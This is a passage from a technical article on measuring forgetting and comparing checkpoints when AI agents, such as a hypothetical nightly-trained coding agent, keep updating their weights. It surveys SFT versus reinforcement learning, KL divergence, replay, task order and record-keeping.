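| First fact varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model could still use the first fact depended much more on how it learned the later facts than on how it had learned the first. The nightly coding agent could therefore pass every test of Monday's lesson on Tuesday morning and still lose the lesson by Friday because of how the later updates work. The experiment doesn't show why the later method matters, because repeated statements also moved the weights further, and larger changes to the weights tend to cause more forgetting.

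The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. Among facts that failed every strict question after training on repeated statements, the original statement typically kept about 69% of its log-probability gain from training. In 225 of 327 wrong answers, the model gave something from a fact it had learned later. This looks like the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, but the probability of one sentence is indirect evidence.

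Even with varied examples, the model's average on 100 general questions, mostly on maths and academic subjects, fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on twenty facts, or nearly a point per fact. The model also became worse at using a new fact given in its prompt. A benchmark with questions only about the twenty facts would have made this training look far better than it was.

### Questions from current events

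Invented facts are easy to control, but a deployed agent has to learn real ones. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces ImprintBench, which automatically generates new tests from news, changes to open-source programming libraries and users' evolving personal histories. It covers six abilities. Suppose a library replaces its function `load_table` with `read_frame`. The coding agent might then face questions like these:

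- Acquisition: what does `read_frame` do?
- Temporal update: which function should new code call?
- Referential resolution: what replaced the function that last year's tutorial used?
- Multi-hop reasoning: given the version of the library that a project uses, will its old script still run?
- Implicit relevance: write a script that loads this table, with no mention of the change
- Boundary awareness: what happened to another function, which the agent has learned nothing about?

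The fifth kind is most like real tickets, since an engineer who wants a table loaded rarely mentions that a function has changed. On the last kind, the agent should admit that it doesn't know. The paper reports systematic failures in systems that look information up and in systems that train on it.

Generating new questions each month makes it less likely that a model has already trained on the answers, but it makes results from different months harder to compare. April's questions may be harder than March's, so it helps to run a frozen copy of the model on both sets to check for a difference in difficulty.

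### Agents that train on their own work

Benchmarks for agents that update their weights seem to be rare. A survey by Hou and colleagues includes a representative, not complete, list of 14 benchmarks and evaluation protocols. Eight cover weight updates, mostly through training on prepared datasets or text collections. Five cover agents or models that learn through memory or stored skills. Only SEAGym combines language-model agents with weight updates. It has a shared training procedure and separate tests on familiar, unfamiliar and old tasks, and it keeps saved versions and cost records. Asawa and colleagues' published results for Continual Learning Bench cover only agents with frozen weights.

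Most benchmarks give every method the same training material, however well or badly the model is doing. The nightly coding agent creates some of its own training material, so it may get few examples that would help it improve a weak skill. GRPO in the experiments above trained on the model's own answers, but the researchers still chose the questions. A benchmark could get closer to deployment by letting each agent's results influence its next tasks, but two agents would then no longer face the same test.

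The feedback is also too clean. Apart from the share prices, these benchmarks mostly train on answers that somebody has checked, or at least on a consistent set of references. In deployment, an engineer may accept a bad patch or reject a good one because of its style. GRPO's trouble with the filings suggests that an update rule can do well with reliable feedback and badly without it. A designer can easily test this by reversing, say, 10% of the pass-or-fail results and running the same stages again.

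Some methods are easier to apply when the boundaries between stages are clear. This version of SDFT uses the last checkpoint of the previous stage as its teacher, and Cartridges builds a new component for each stage. The coding agent has a boundary every night, but Tuesday's tickets mix the same kinds of work as Monday's. Someone would have to decide how often to replace the teacher without guidance from the benchmark results.

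The main results in these studies come from models with 0.8 to 13 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The early finding that larger models forget more is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because it came from models whose scores ended near chance. A much larger model might learn a new fact with less disruption, or it might have more skills to damage. A company that runs such a model can best use these benchmarks as templates for its own tests, and their scores poorly predict how much its agent will forget.

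## Weighing forgetting against what was learned

An agent that learns nothing also forgets nothing, so a forgetting score alone favours small updates. To compare two update rules fairly, an evaluator has to measure how much each one forgets when both have learned the same amount.

### Reading the trade-off

Suppose the company wants to teach the agent database migrations, where it scores 40%, without damaging its other skills, where it averages 80%. The company tries two update rules, each at three training strengths, which it sets by changing the learning rate (the size of each step in the weights) or the number of steps.

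| Training strength | Rule A: migrations | Rule A: other skills | Rule B: migrations | Rule B: other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 48 | 79 | 52 | 80 |
| Medium | 56 | 74 | 60 | 78 |
| Strong | 64 | 66 | 68 | 75 |

If the company ran A lightly and B strongly, it would see that A forgot 1 point and B forgot 5, and it might pick A. But A gained only 8 points on migrations in that run, while B gained 28. It's better to plot every run as a point, with the migration score along the bottom and the score on other skills up the side, and compare the two curves at the same migration score. At 60% on migrations, rule B scores 78% on the other skills, a loss of 2 points. Rule A has no run at 60%, but a straight line between its medium and strong runs gives 70% on the other skills, a loss of 10 points.

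The evaluator drops any run that another run of the same rule beats on both scores. The remaining runs form the rule's Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs it achieved. If two rules' frontiers cross, the choice between them depends on how much new skill the company needs. Trying more settings for a rule gives it more chances of a lucky run, so the winning runs are worth retesting on new items.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) give a real example of an update that was too weak in *Retaining by Doing*. They used SFT to train models on their own correct answers. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short of the original target score, even with more passes through the data.

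LoRA adapters raise the same question. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA does both compared with training all the weights. That result alone doesn't settle whether adapters offer a better trade-off or are just a weaker form of training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports severe forgetting even with standard LoRA training. Its remedy mixes in text that stands in for the model's earlier training data, and penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a weak penalty, this improved the trade-off, since the models learned as much as with standard LoRA and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

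### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) drew frontiers for SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry or tool use, and measured its old skills on six unrelated benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. For maths and chemistry, the SFT demonstrations were correct solutions from other models. They trained dozens of models, kept those within 2 points of each frontier, and fitted a curve through them.

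With GRPO, the old skills hardly changed as the new-task score rose. SFT improved the new-task score but weakened the old skills, most severely in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. The listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so luck in picking the best runs should have favoured SFT. In a separate chemistry test, SFT models with 7 and 14 billion weights had much the same trade-off.

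Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on three target tasks. In this table, "drop" is the average decline in performance on tasks not used in training, including two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
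| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In three of the six rows, GRPO learned more and forgot less than SFT, so those rows show no trade-off. On instruction following, SFT learned more, which may have caused some of its extra forgetting.

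Both groups attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model trains on text it has just generated. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and in most cases this barely affected forgetting. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method. Models trained with it forgot little, but sometimes they had also learned little, so several of those comparisons are weak. The most useful comparison is Qwen on arithmetic, where the gains were similar, at 11.9 points for REINFORCE and 10.4 for SFT. SFT lost 29.2 points elsewhere, while REINFORCE lost none.

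The training text has to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues ran two passes of SFT on correct answers generated once, from the starting model, the model still forgot a lot. Generating new answers before each pass removed most of the forgetting. This is encouraging for the nightly coding agent, whose patches come from the current checkpoint. But SFT on the engineers' rewrites is off-policy, because the checkpoint didn't generate them.

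Training on someone else's text, even when it is correct, can make a model worse at earlier tasks because the model also learns that person's style. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple classifier that can express the same answer in several ways, such as "4" or "four". SFT fits the teacher's preferred wording as well as the answer, while reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally. They prove that fitting the wording can be enough to cause errors on an earlier task, even if every demonstration is correct. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model starts with no preferred wording, which is unrealistic for a language model. Still, learning an engineer's habits in naming and layout could plausibly have a similar effect.

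Reinforcement learning does not always protect old skills. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images on five recent reasoning tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. Both SFT and reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that some earlier studies made retention look easy by using old datasets that the models may have seen before. They have a reason to stress the problem because they are promoting their own remedy, but reinforcement learning also caused forgetting in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did. A year of nightly updates is probably more like a long sequence of tasks than one short training run, so the company shouldn't count on GRPO to prevent forgetting.

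### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under any update rule. The best they found was KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible answers. For a task $x$, a starting model $\pi_0$ and an updated model $\pi$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

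The sum runs over every possible answer $y$, and the evaluator averages it over many tasks. The average is zero if the models agree exactly, and large if the updated model almost never gives answers that the starting model often gave.

Suppose a bug has two correct fixes, X and Y:

| | Fix X | Fix Y | Wrong fix | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
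| After SFT on fix Y | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.63 |

Both updated models fix the bug 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards either fix, so in this idealised case the model still writes X six times as often as Y. SFT on the work of an engineer who always writes Y makes Y the more common fix, which requires a much larger shift from the original model.

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small image network that could sort both digits and clothing and trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They then compared how much the network forgot about clothing with the KL divergence between the original and further-trained networks on the new digit task. Across about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved partway, a single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning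 that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. Swapping the two models in the KL formula gave 0.93, so the direction made little difference.

A network trained with SFT on the set of correct labels closest to its original predictions forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting by keeping the model close to where it started.

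If the rule held generally, the company could predict forgetting each night from that day's tickets alone. But the fit was weaker for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, and other groups have found weaker relationships still. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. In one of their Qwen models, SFT on general knowledge produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points, while GRPO on arithmetic produced a KL of 34.9 and a drop of less than 1 point. A KL limit set on one kind of task could therefore be badly wrong for another. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six training methods.

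In their 2026 paper, Luo and colleagues offer an explanation. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, so KL on the new task can predict it only if the new and old tasks are similar. They prove a limit based on KL measured on the old tasks:

$$\text{change in old-task score} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

$B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL per token. With pass-or-fail scoring, 100-token answers and a $D$ of 0.0002, the score can fall by at most 10 points. With 10,000-token answers, the limit is 100 points, the full range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. The coding agent writes long answers, so measuring KL on old tickets may give a useful warning but can't replace testing the agent on those tickets.

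Weight distance does poorly for a simpler reason. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage from a small update depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the old-task error has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ to the error, while moving the second by the same amount adds about 0.005.

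Elastic weight consolidation, an established remedy for forgetting, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Yu and colleagues tried it on two small models that trained LoRA adapters on their own correct answers to questions about anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Final scores were 0.1 to 1.4 points higher with the penalty. Dentistry, the last subject, also improved slightly, so there is no sign that the penalty worked by suppressing new learning, but gains this small could be noise.

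### Training repeatedly on the same experience

GRPO needs several attempts at each task, but a deployed agent often gets only one. CLaaS, the system that Fallah and colleagues used to train a model under attack, gets more out of each attempt by keeping it in a buffer and training on it repeatedly. A maximum age sets how many weight updates an attempt can stay for. They tried several ages with SDPO and with REINFORCE++, a method that learns from a score alone:

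| Final success rate (%) | Age 1 | Age 5 | Age 25 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2 | 35.8 | 43.9 | collapsed |
| SDPO | 45.3 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 75.2 |

The untrained model scored 27.2%. Reuse helped a lot, but a stored attempt becomes more off-policy with each later update. CLaaS compares each attempt's probability under the current weights with its probability when the agent made it, and limits the influence of attempts where the two differ too much. This limit was not enough for REINFORCE++ at age 50. The maximum age of stored attempts is effectively another setting for training strength, so an evaluator should vary it when drawing a frontier.

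At its best setting, SDPO lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios. PPO lost 5.4 points and reached only 49.0%, so SDPO led to less forgetting and a higher score. An agent that learned only in context lost 8.9 points and finished at 24.1%, below the untrained model. All these scenarios test the same skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to resist manipulative users became worse at helping ordinary ones.

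A company can also protect old skills by replaying examples of them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) examines this in a simplified model. If old examples make up a tenth of the SFT data, the ideal result of training gives the old behaviour a weight of one tenth. With no old examples, its weight falls to zero.

### Learning from users' reactions

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes the closest published experiment to the nightly coding agent. A language model with 0.6 billion weights worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night a judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and a training job updated a LoRA adapter on those attempts and on recent lessons. Kongsilp tested the agent on 50 held-out tasks, usually every morning, and repeated the experiment with different judges and random seeds.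 There were 127 runs, including those on a second benchmark, and some lasted a year.

When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and a year-long run finished at 61. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. A one-week evaluation would have shown only a modest difference between the two judging methods. Five year-long runs in which the model also received the user's comments ended at an average score of 5. Changing the adapter's design, including freezing older adapters and adding new ones, didn't stop the decline.

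Kongsilp then had a separate, frozen model judge the attempts from the user's reaction. One version counted polite thanks as approval. A user who had received nothing might thank the agent for trying, and the agent would train on that failure. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, after training on one to three such failures. A later version ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons came from failed attempts. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline.

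Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the lessons were failures (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs judged from user reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

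These were very small models with simulated users, and they mainly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something in 19% of test tasks. After two weeks with the accurate judge, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases didn't match the requests any better. A coding agent has subtler skills to lose, and one bad lesson would probably matter less among a full day's tickets.

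A second experiment used a customer-service benchmark in which customers can't see whether the agent has changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure, and 80% of the lessons the judge accepted came from failures. The overall score of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. An engineer who approves a patch without running it is in much the same position as those customers, so the company should check approvals against test results before training on them.

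Even with only correct lessons, the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%. With three runs and 20 to 40 test tasks per subject, the airline gain could be noise, but the telecom loss is less likely to be. The nightly coding agent could get worse at other work in the same way if most of its successful tickets are easy bug fixes.

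## Comparing checkpoints that have seen different experience

Suppose two teams at the coding company each run a copy of the agent, both started from the same checkpoint in January. The payments team trains its copy with update rule A, and the data team uses rule B. In June the company tests both copies on a probe set that neither has trained on. The payments copy scores 70 and the data copy scores 64.

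The 6-point gap doesn't show that rule A is better, because it could have at least five causes. The rules differ, and so do the tickets. The tickets also arrived in a different order, and one team may have filed more of them. Finally, training involves chance, so two copies with the same rule and the same tickets would still get somewhat different scores. Comparing each copy with its own frozen twin would show how much it gained, but one copy may have gained more because its team's tickets were more useful for training.

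The amount of experience is the easiest difference to remove, provided the company has kept its old checkpoints. If the payments copy has trained on 6,000 tickets and the data copy on 4,000, the company can test the payments checkpoint saved on the night that copy reached 4,000.

### A two-by-two swap

To separate the rule from the tickets, the company can train each rule on both teams' tickets. Call the payments tickets stream X and the data tickets stream Y:

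| Score | Stream X | Stream Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 70 | 63 |
| Rule B | 68 | 64 |

Rule A is 2 points ahead on stream X and 1 point behind on stream Y. The effect of the rule is the average of those differences, and the effect of the stream is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{rule} = \frac{(70-68)+(63-64)}{2} = 0.5$$

$$\text{stream} = \frac{(70-63)+(68-64)}{2} = 5.5$$

Together they make up the original 6-point gap, so nearly all of it came from the tickets. If the data team had used rule A, its copy would have scored 63 instead of 64.

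The averages leave out the interaction, which is how much the advantage of rule A changes from one stream to the other:

$$(70-68)-(63-64) = 3$$

If this is real, the company has no single best rule. It should keep A for payments and B for data.

It may not be real, though. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 1 point, the rule and stream effects also have standard errors of 1 point, and the interaction has one of 2 points. Only the stream effect is then clearly distinguishable from noise.

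Testing the same checkpoints again won't give the right standard error, because chance also enters during training. *From Acting to Learning* (Yan, Jie and colleagues, 2026) repeated four training runs of a small language-model agent with the same data, settings, random seed and graphics card. All four repeats produced different weights. One score didn't change, two moved by 1.6 points, and one fell by 4.7 points, or 3 of the 64 test tasks. Retesting two saved checkpoints gave exactly the same scores, which suggests that the differences arose in training. The company would therefore need to run the training for every cell of its table several times before trusting a gap of a point or two.

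### Replaying tasks or replaying sessions

The swap needs a score for rule B on the payments tickets, but the payments team has only used rule A. The company can get this score by replaying the payments tickets under rule B, either as tasks or as recorded sessions.

To replay tasks, the company gives a new copy the old tickets and restores the code repository to its state when each ticket arrived. The copy makes its own attempts, the test suite grades them, and rule B trains on the results. The new sessions will differ from the old ones, which is desirable because a copy that is bad at something needs to learn from its own failures. The score estimates how rule B would have done on these tickets if the tickets hadn't depended on the agent.

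Some inputs in the log depended on what the old copy did. For example, the payments copy may have introduced a bug in March that led to a ticket in April, and a replay gives the new copy that ticket even if the new copy would never have caused the bug. The log also contains engineers' replies to the old copy's patches, which make no sense as replies to different patches.

The company can train on test results alone, or have a language model play the engineer. With a simulated engineer, the comparison also depends on how that engineer behaves. A simulator that thanks the agent for failed work, like the users in Kongsilp's online shop, could favour a rule that ignores thanks. Trying two quite different simulators would show whether the same rule wins with both. The company should also replay rule A on rule A's own stream. If that copy scores 65 and the live one scored 70, the replay has probably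 left out something important.

Replaying sessions means training on the recorded text, including the old copy's actions and the engineers' replies. Both rules then get identical data without any simulation. The result estimates how much a model learns with each rule from a fixed set of examples. But a copy trained with rule B would have produced different sessions in real use. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), outside sessions can show a model behaviour that it wouldn't reliably produce by itself, while its own sessions improve it in the situations it gets into.

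For some update rules, session replay isn't valid at all. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, another model's sessions work for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and for training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not for GRPO. GRPO's full formula compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that generated it, and assumes both belong to the same agent. Comparing SFT with GRPO by session replay would therefore put GRPO at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in live use.

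Even when the learning rule accepts outside data, two agents can learn very different amounts from the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired two agents with the same network design on Atari video games. One agent played, and both trained on its games in the same order. The agent that did not play generally failed to learn the games properly, even though its partner learned them.

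In another version, the passive agent began as a copy of a trained player. The player then stopped learning and only generated new play for the copy to train on. The copy still got rapidly worse at all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that are rare in the data. The passive agent can overrate such an action, and because it never plays during training, it never gets the bad result that would correct the mistake. When the player acted more randomly, and so tried more of these actions, the passive agent did better relative to the player. These agents estimated the value of every possible action, which SFT and GRPO don't do, so a coding agent might suffer less.

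An evaluator might also want to use the payments logs to estimate how well the finished data copy would do on payments work, without running it. A standard method gives each logged session a weight that depends on how likely the new agent would have been to take the same actions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything before it. Suppose a session has 20 steps. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight is about 38. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.01, so the estimate can depend almost entirely on a few sessions with large weights.

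*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) avoids these weights by training a simulator on the logs and running the new agent in it. The paper reports accurate rankings of agents on several kinds of task, although the simulator's errors can still build up from step to step.

Neither method can recover the outcome of an action the old agent never tried. If the payments copy always reran unreliable tests, we can't tell from the logs whether rewriting them would have worked. For a coding agent, running the new checkpoint on the saved repository is usually simpler and safer.

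### The order of the tasks

Replaying the same tickets in a different order can also change the result. Bell and Lawrence found in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) that some orders caused significantly more forgetting than others, and noted that published benchmark results rarely include the exact order.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, ran what amounts to a much larger version of the swap. They trained networks to predict where road users would go in four kinds of road layout. They tried four methods in all 24 possible orders, three times each, for a total of 288 runs. They then divided up the variation in prediction error on each task just after training on it:

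| Share of variation (%) | All 24 orders | 18 orders that don't start with urban merging |
|---|---|---|
| Task order | 71.3 | 30.6 |
| Method | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Interaction of order and method | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| Chance in training | 16.0 | 50.8 |

The large effect of order in the first column came almost entirely from which task was first. Urban merging had only 5,378 examples, while the other tasks had between about 51,000 and 134,000. Networks that started with urban merging missed the true position by 21.5 metres on average, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other starting tasks. Among the remaining orders, chance was the largest source of variation. A deployed agent is already trained when its stream begins, so the second column is probably the better guide for the coding company.

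The experiment also shows that chance differences can easily look like an effect of task order. Two of the 24 orders differed only in their last two tasks but produced opposite rankings of the four methods. Li, Lin and colleagues traced both rankings to chance differences on the first task, which was the same in both orders. Every method came first in at least three orders, but the winner was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only four orders.

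Task order has had mixed effects on language-model agents. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026), an agent that fine-tunes its weights on its own successes in household tasks scored between 78.2% and 78.7% in three task orders. Agents that learn by keeping notes seem more sensitive to order. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested one on web-browsing tasks. It gained 1.5 points from its notes in the benchmark's usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but lost 4.5 points when they shuffled the tasks. For another note-keeping agent, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from randomness in the model's answers.

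Task order can also change scores a lot without changing how the methods rank. In *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robot tasks, elastic weight consolidation had an average performance of 0.66 in the standard order and 0.46 in a shuffled one. PackNet, which sets aside part of the network for each task, fell from 0.87 to 0.82. The methods ranked the same in all three orders tested, probably because the gaps between their scores were so wide.

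### ContinualDrive

An operator with several updated checkpoints needs to know which is best and whether any of them beats the one already in use. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built the ContinualDrive benchmark around this comparison. They update two programs that plan a car's path, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving situations, one group after another. They compare every later checkpoint with the starting planner, a fixed and fully tested version called the anchor checkpoint.

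They compared four update methods, each with the same number of training updates. One changes all the weights, and another trains adapters alone. The other two also train adapters, but one mixes in stored examples from earlier groups and the other restricts the direction of each update to protect earlier learning. Each method went through the groups twice in forward order, with different random seeds, and once in reverse. The main test was a set of 56 simulated drives. Diffusion Planner started with a score of 0.823 and finished with these:

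| Final driving score | Forward, seed 1 | Forward, seed 2 | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapters alone | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with stored examples | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with restricted updates | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

Stored examples appear to be worth 0.51 in the first column but only 0.01 in the last. One group, labelled stationary traffic, explains most of the difference. Training on this group badly damaged the planner that used adapters alone, wherever the group came in the sequence. The group came last in the forward order, so the damage showed in the final test, but it came first in the reverse order, and later updates had repaired most of the damage by the end.

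The nightly coding agent could have the same problem. If the company compares its two copies on a single morning, the result may depend on which copy happened to train on a damaging batch the night before. Testing several recent checkpoints of each copy, and reporting the worst score as well as the average, would make a single bad batch much less likely to decide the comparison.

Li, Mao and colleagues also counted how often the better of two methods changed. Four methods make six pairs, and nine performance measures give 54 comparisons for each planner:

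| Which method was better | Diffusion Planner | PlanTF |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all three runs | 22 | 36 |
| Changed only when the order was reversed | 26 | 15 |
| Changed only between seeds | 3 | 1 |
| Remaining comparisons | 3 | 2 |

The last row contains the comparisons left out of the published counts, presumably ties and comparisons that changed both ways. Even if all of them changed between seeds, the seed would have changed at most 6 comparisons for Diffusion Planner and 3 for PlanTF. Reversing the order changed at least 26 and 15, respectively. The rankings in this experiment therefore depended far more on order than on the seed.

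It is less clear how far this generalises. The 54 comparisons come from scoring the same few runs in nine ways, so they are far from independent. There was only one pair of seeds, and reversing the whole sequence is a drastic change.

The result also depends on the choice of measures. Five of the nine score the planned path without letting the car drive it. On the four simulated-driving measures alone, order had a much smaller effect for Diffusion Planner. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.73 between seeds and 0.52 between the forward and reverse orders. For PlanTF, the averages were 0.89 and 0.27, so order still had a large effect.

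Results on individual test items also varied by chance. Pairs of PlanTF runs with the same method and order but different seeds had different pass/fail results on 4 to 13 of the 56 drives. If the coding company's two copies differ on a similar share of tickets, the company can't assume that their experience is the reason.

None of the four methods measurably improved on the deployed planner's simulated driving in any of the 24 runs. On a larger set of 630 drives, all eight final checkpoints tested scored lower than the deployed planner, though the best was fairly close, at 0.829 against 0.851. Comparing the methods only with one another would have identified a best method, even though the operator would have done better to keep the deployed planner.

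Backward transfer would not have shown the problem in PlanTF, because its driving on a group had typically already worsened by the end of training on that group. Over the 12 runs, backward transfer averaged −0.007, but the final checkpoints scored 0.135 below the deployed planner.

Comparing checkpoints on recorded drives was also misleading. When Li, Mao and colleagues measured how closely PlanTF's planned paths matched the recorded ones, the final checkpoint beat the deployed planner in 6 of the 12 runs. In simulation, where the car's own moves determined what happened next, the final checkpoint did worse in all 12. The results also depended on whether the other simulated vehicles repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car. In PlanTF's reverse-order run, the best method with one kind of traffic was the worst with the other. The behaviour of a simulated engineer could affect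 a comparison of coding agents in the same way.

### Equal amounts of different experience

Two checkpoints trained on the same number of examples can have had very unequal experience. Yan, Jie and colleagues measured how much this matters by training 288 copies of a language model with 4 billion weights. The examples came from two pools of actions recorded during successful household tasks in a text-based simulator. Each copy trained on 768 examples, counting repeats, in the same number of updates. Only the random seeds and the choice of examples differed.

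They compared nine ways of choosing. Some picked examples at random, and others picked the actions that the starting model considered least likely. A third approach worked out how each example would change the weights and chose those closest to the changes produced by 40 sample actions from the kinds of task in the test. Each approach ran either with a fixed mix of tasks and actions or with a free choice of mix:

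| Success rate (%) | Pool 1, fixed mix | Pool 1, free choice | Pool 2, fixed mix | Pool 2, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3 | 73.2 | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Least likely actions | 78.9 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Closest weight changes | 77.3 | 81.4 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

The model scored 67.2% before training. The three choices not shown kept the fixed mix and mostly did worse, and one lowered the model's score to 65.2%. Within the first pool alone, averages ranged from 72.1% to 81.4% across the nine choices.

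The table also shows that the weight-change method's advantage over random choice depended on whether the mix in the first pool was fixed. With a fixed mix, the two methods did equally well, so an experiment with only that mix would have missed the advantage. With a free choice, the weight-change method was 8.3 points ahead, because the extra freedom helped it and hurt random choice.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the 40 sample actions, which gave the method information about the test that the other approaches lacked. The length of the chosen examples may also have contributed. Yan, Jie and colleagues looked for a way to equalise length but found none that kept enough of the contrast between good and bad matches.

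The advantage held up on a new set of tasks, where the method beat random choice by 7.0 points on average and choosing the least likely actions by 5.0. But with free choice in the second pool, its lead over random choice ranged from 0.8 to 9.8 points across the eight starting seeds, so a single pair of training runs could have produced a very different result. The experiment covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether the best choice for one night is also the best over a hundred nights.

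Any filter the coding company applies to its sessions is effectively part of the update rule. In a swap, rule A should therefore keep its own filter when it trains on the data team's tickets. Otherwise the company is testing a combination of rule and filter that nobody uses.

### Records for rebuilding a checkpoint

The company can only run these comparisons if it knows how each checkpoint came about. Li, Mao and colleagues write an update as a formula that doubles as a list of what to save:

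$$(\theta_k, M_k) = U(\theta_{k-1}, M_{k-1};\, D_k, B_k, \xi)$$

The update rule $U$ turns the parent checkpoint $\theta_{k-1}$ into a new one, $\theta_k$. $M$ is anything else that carries over between updates, such as stored examples. $D_k$ is the new data, $B_k$ is the number of training steps, and $\xi$ is the random seed. For the nightly coding agent, the record should include:

- the parent checkpoint, with a hash (a short code computed from the weights) to prove which one it was
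- everything else the job carried over, including stored examples and the running averages that many training programs keep
- the exact sessions and rewards that remained after filtering, since a list of ticket numbers isn't enough
- for rules such as GRPO, the probabilities the agent gave its own actions at the time
- the order in which the job processed the data
- the learning rate, the number of steps and all other settings, along with the version of the training code
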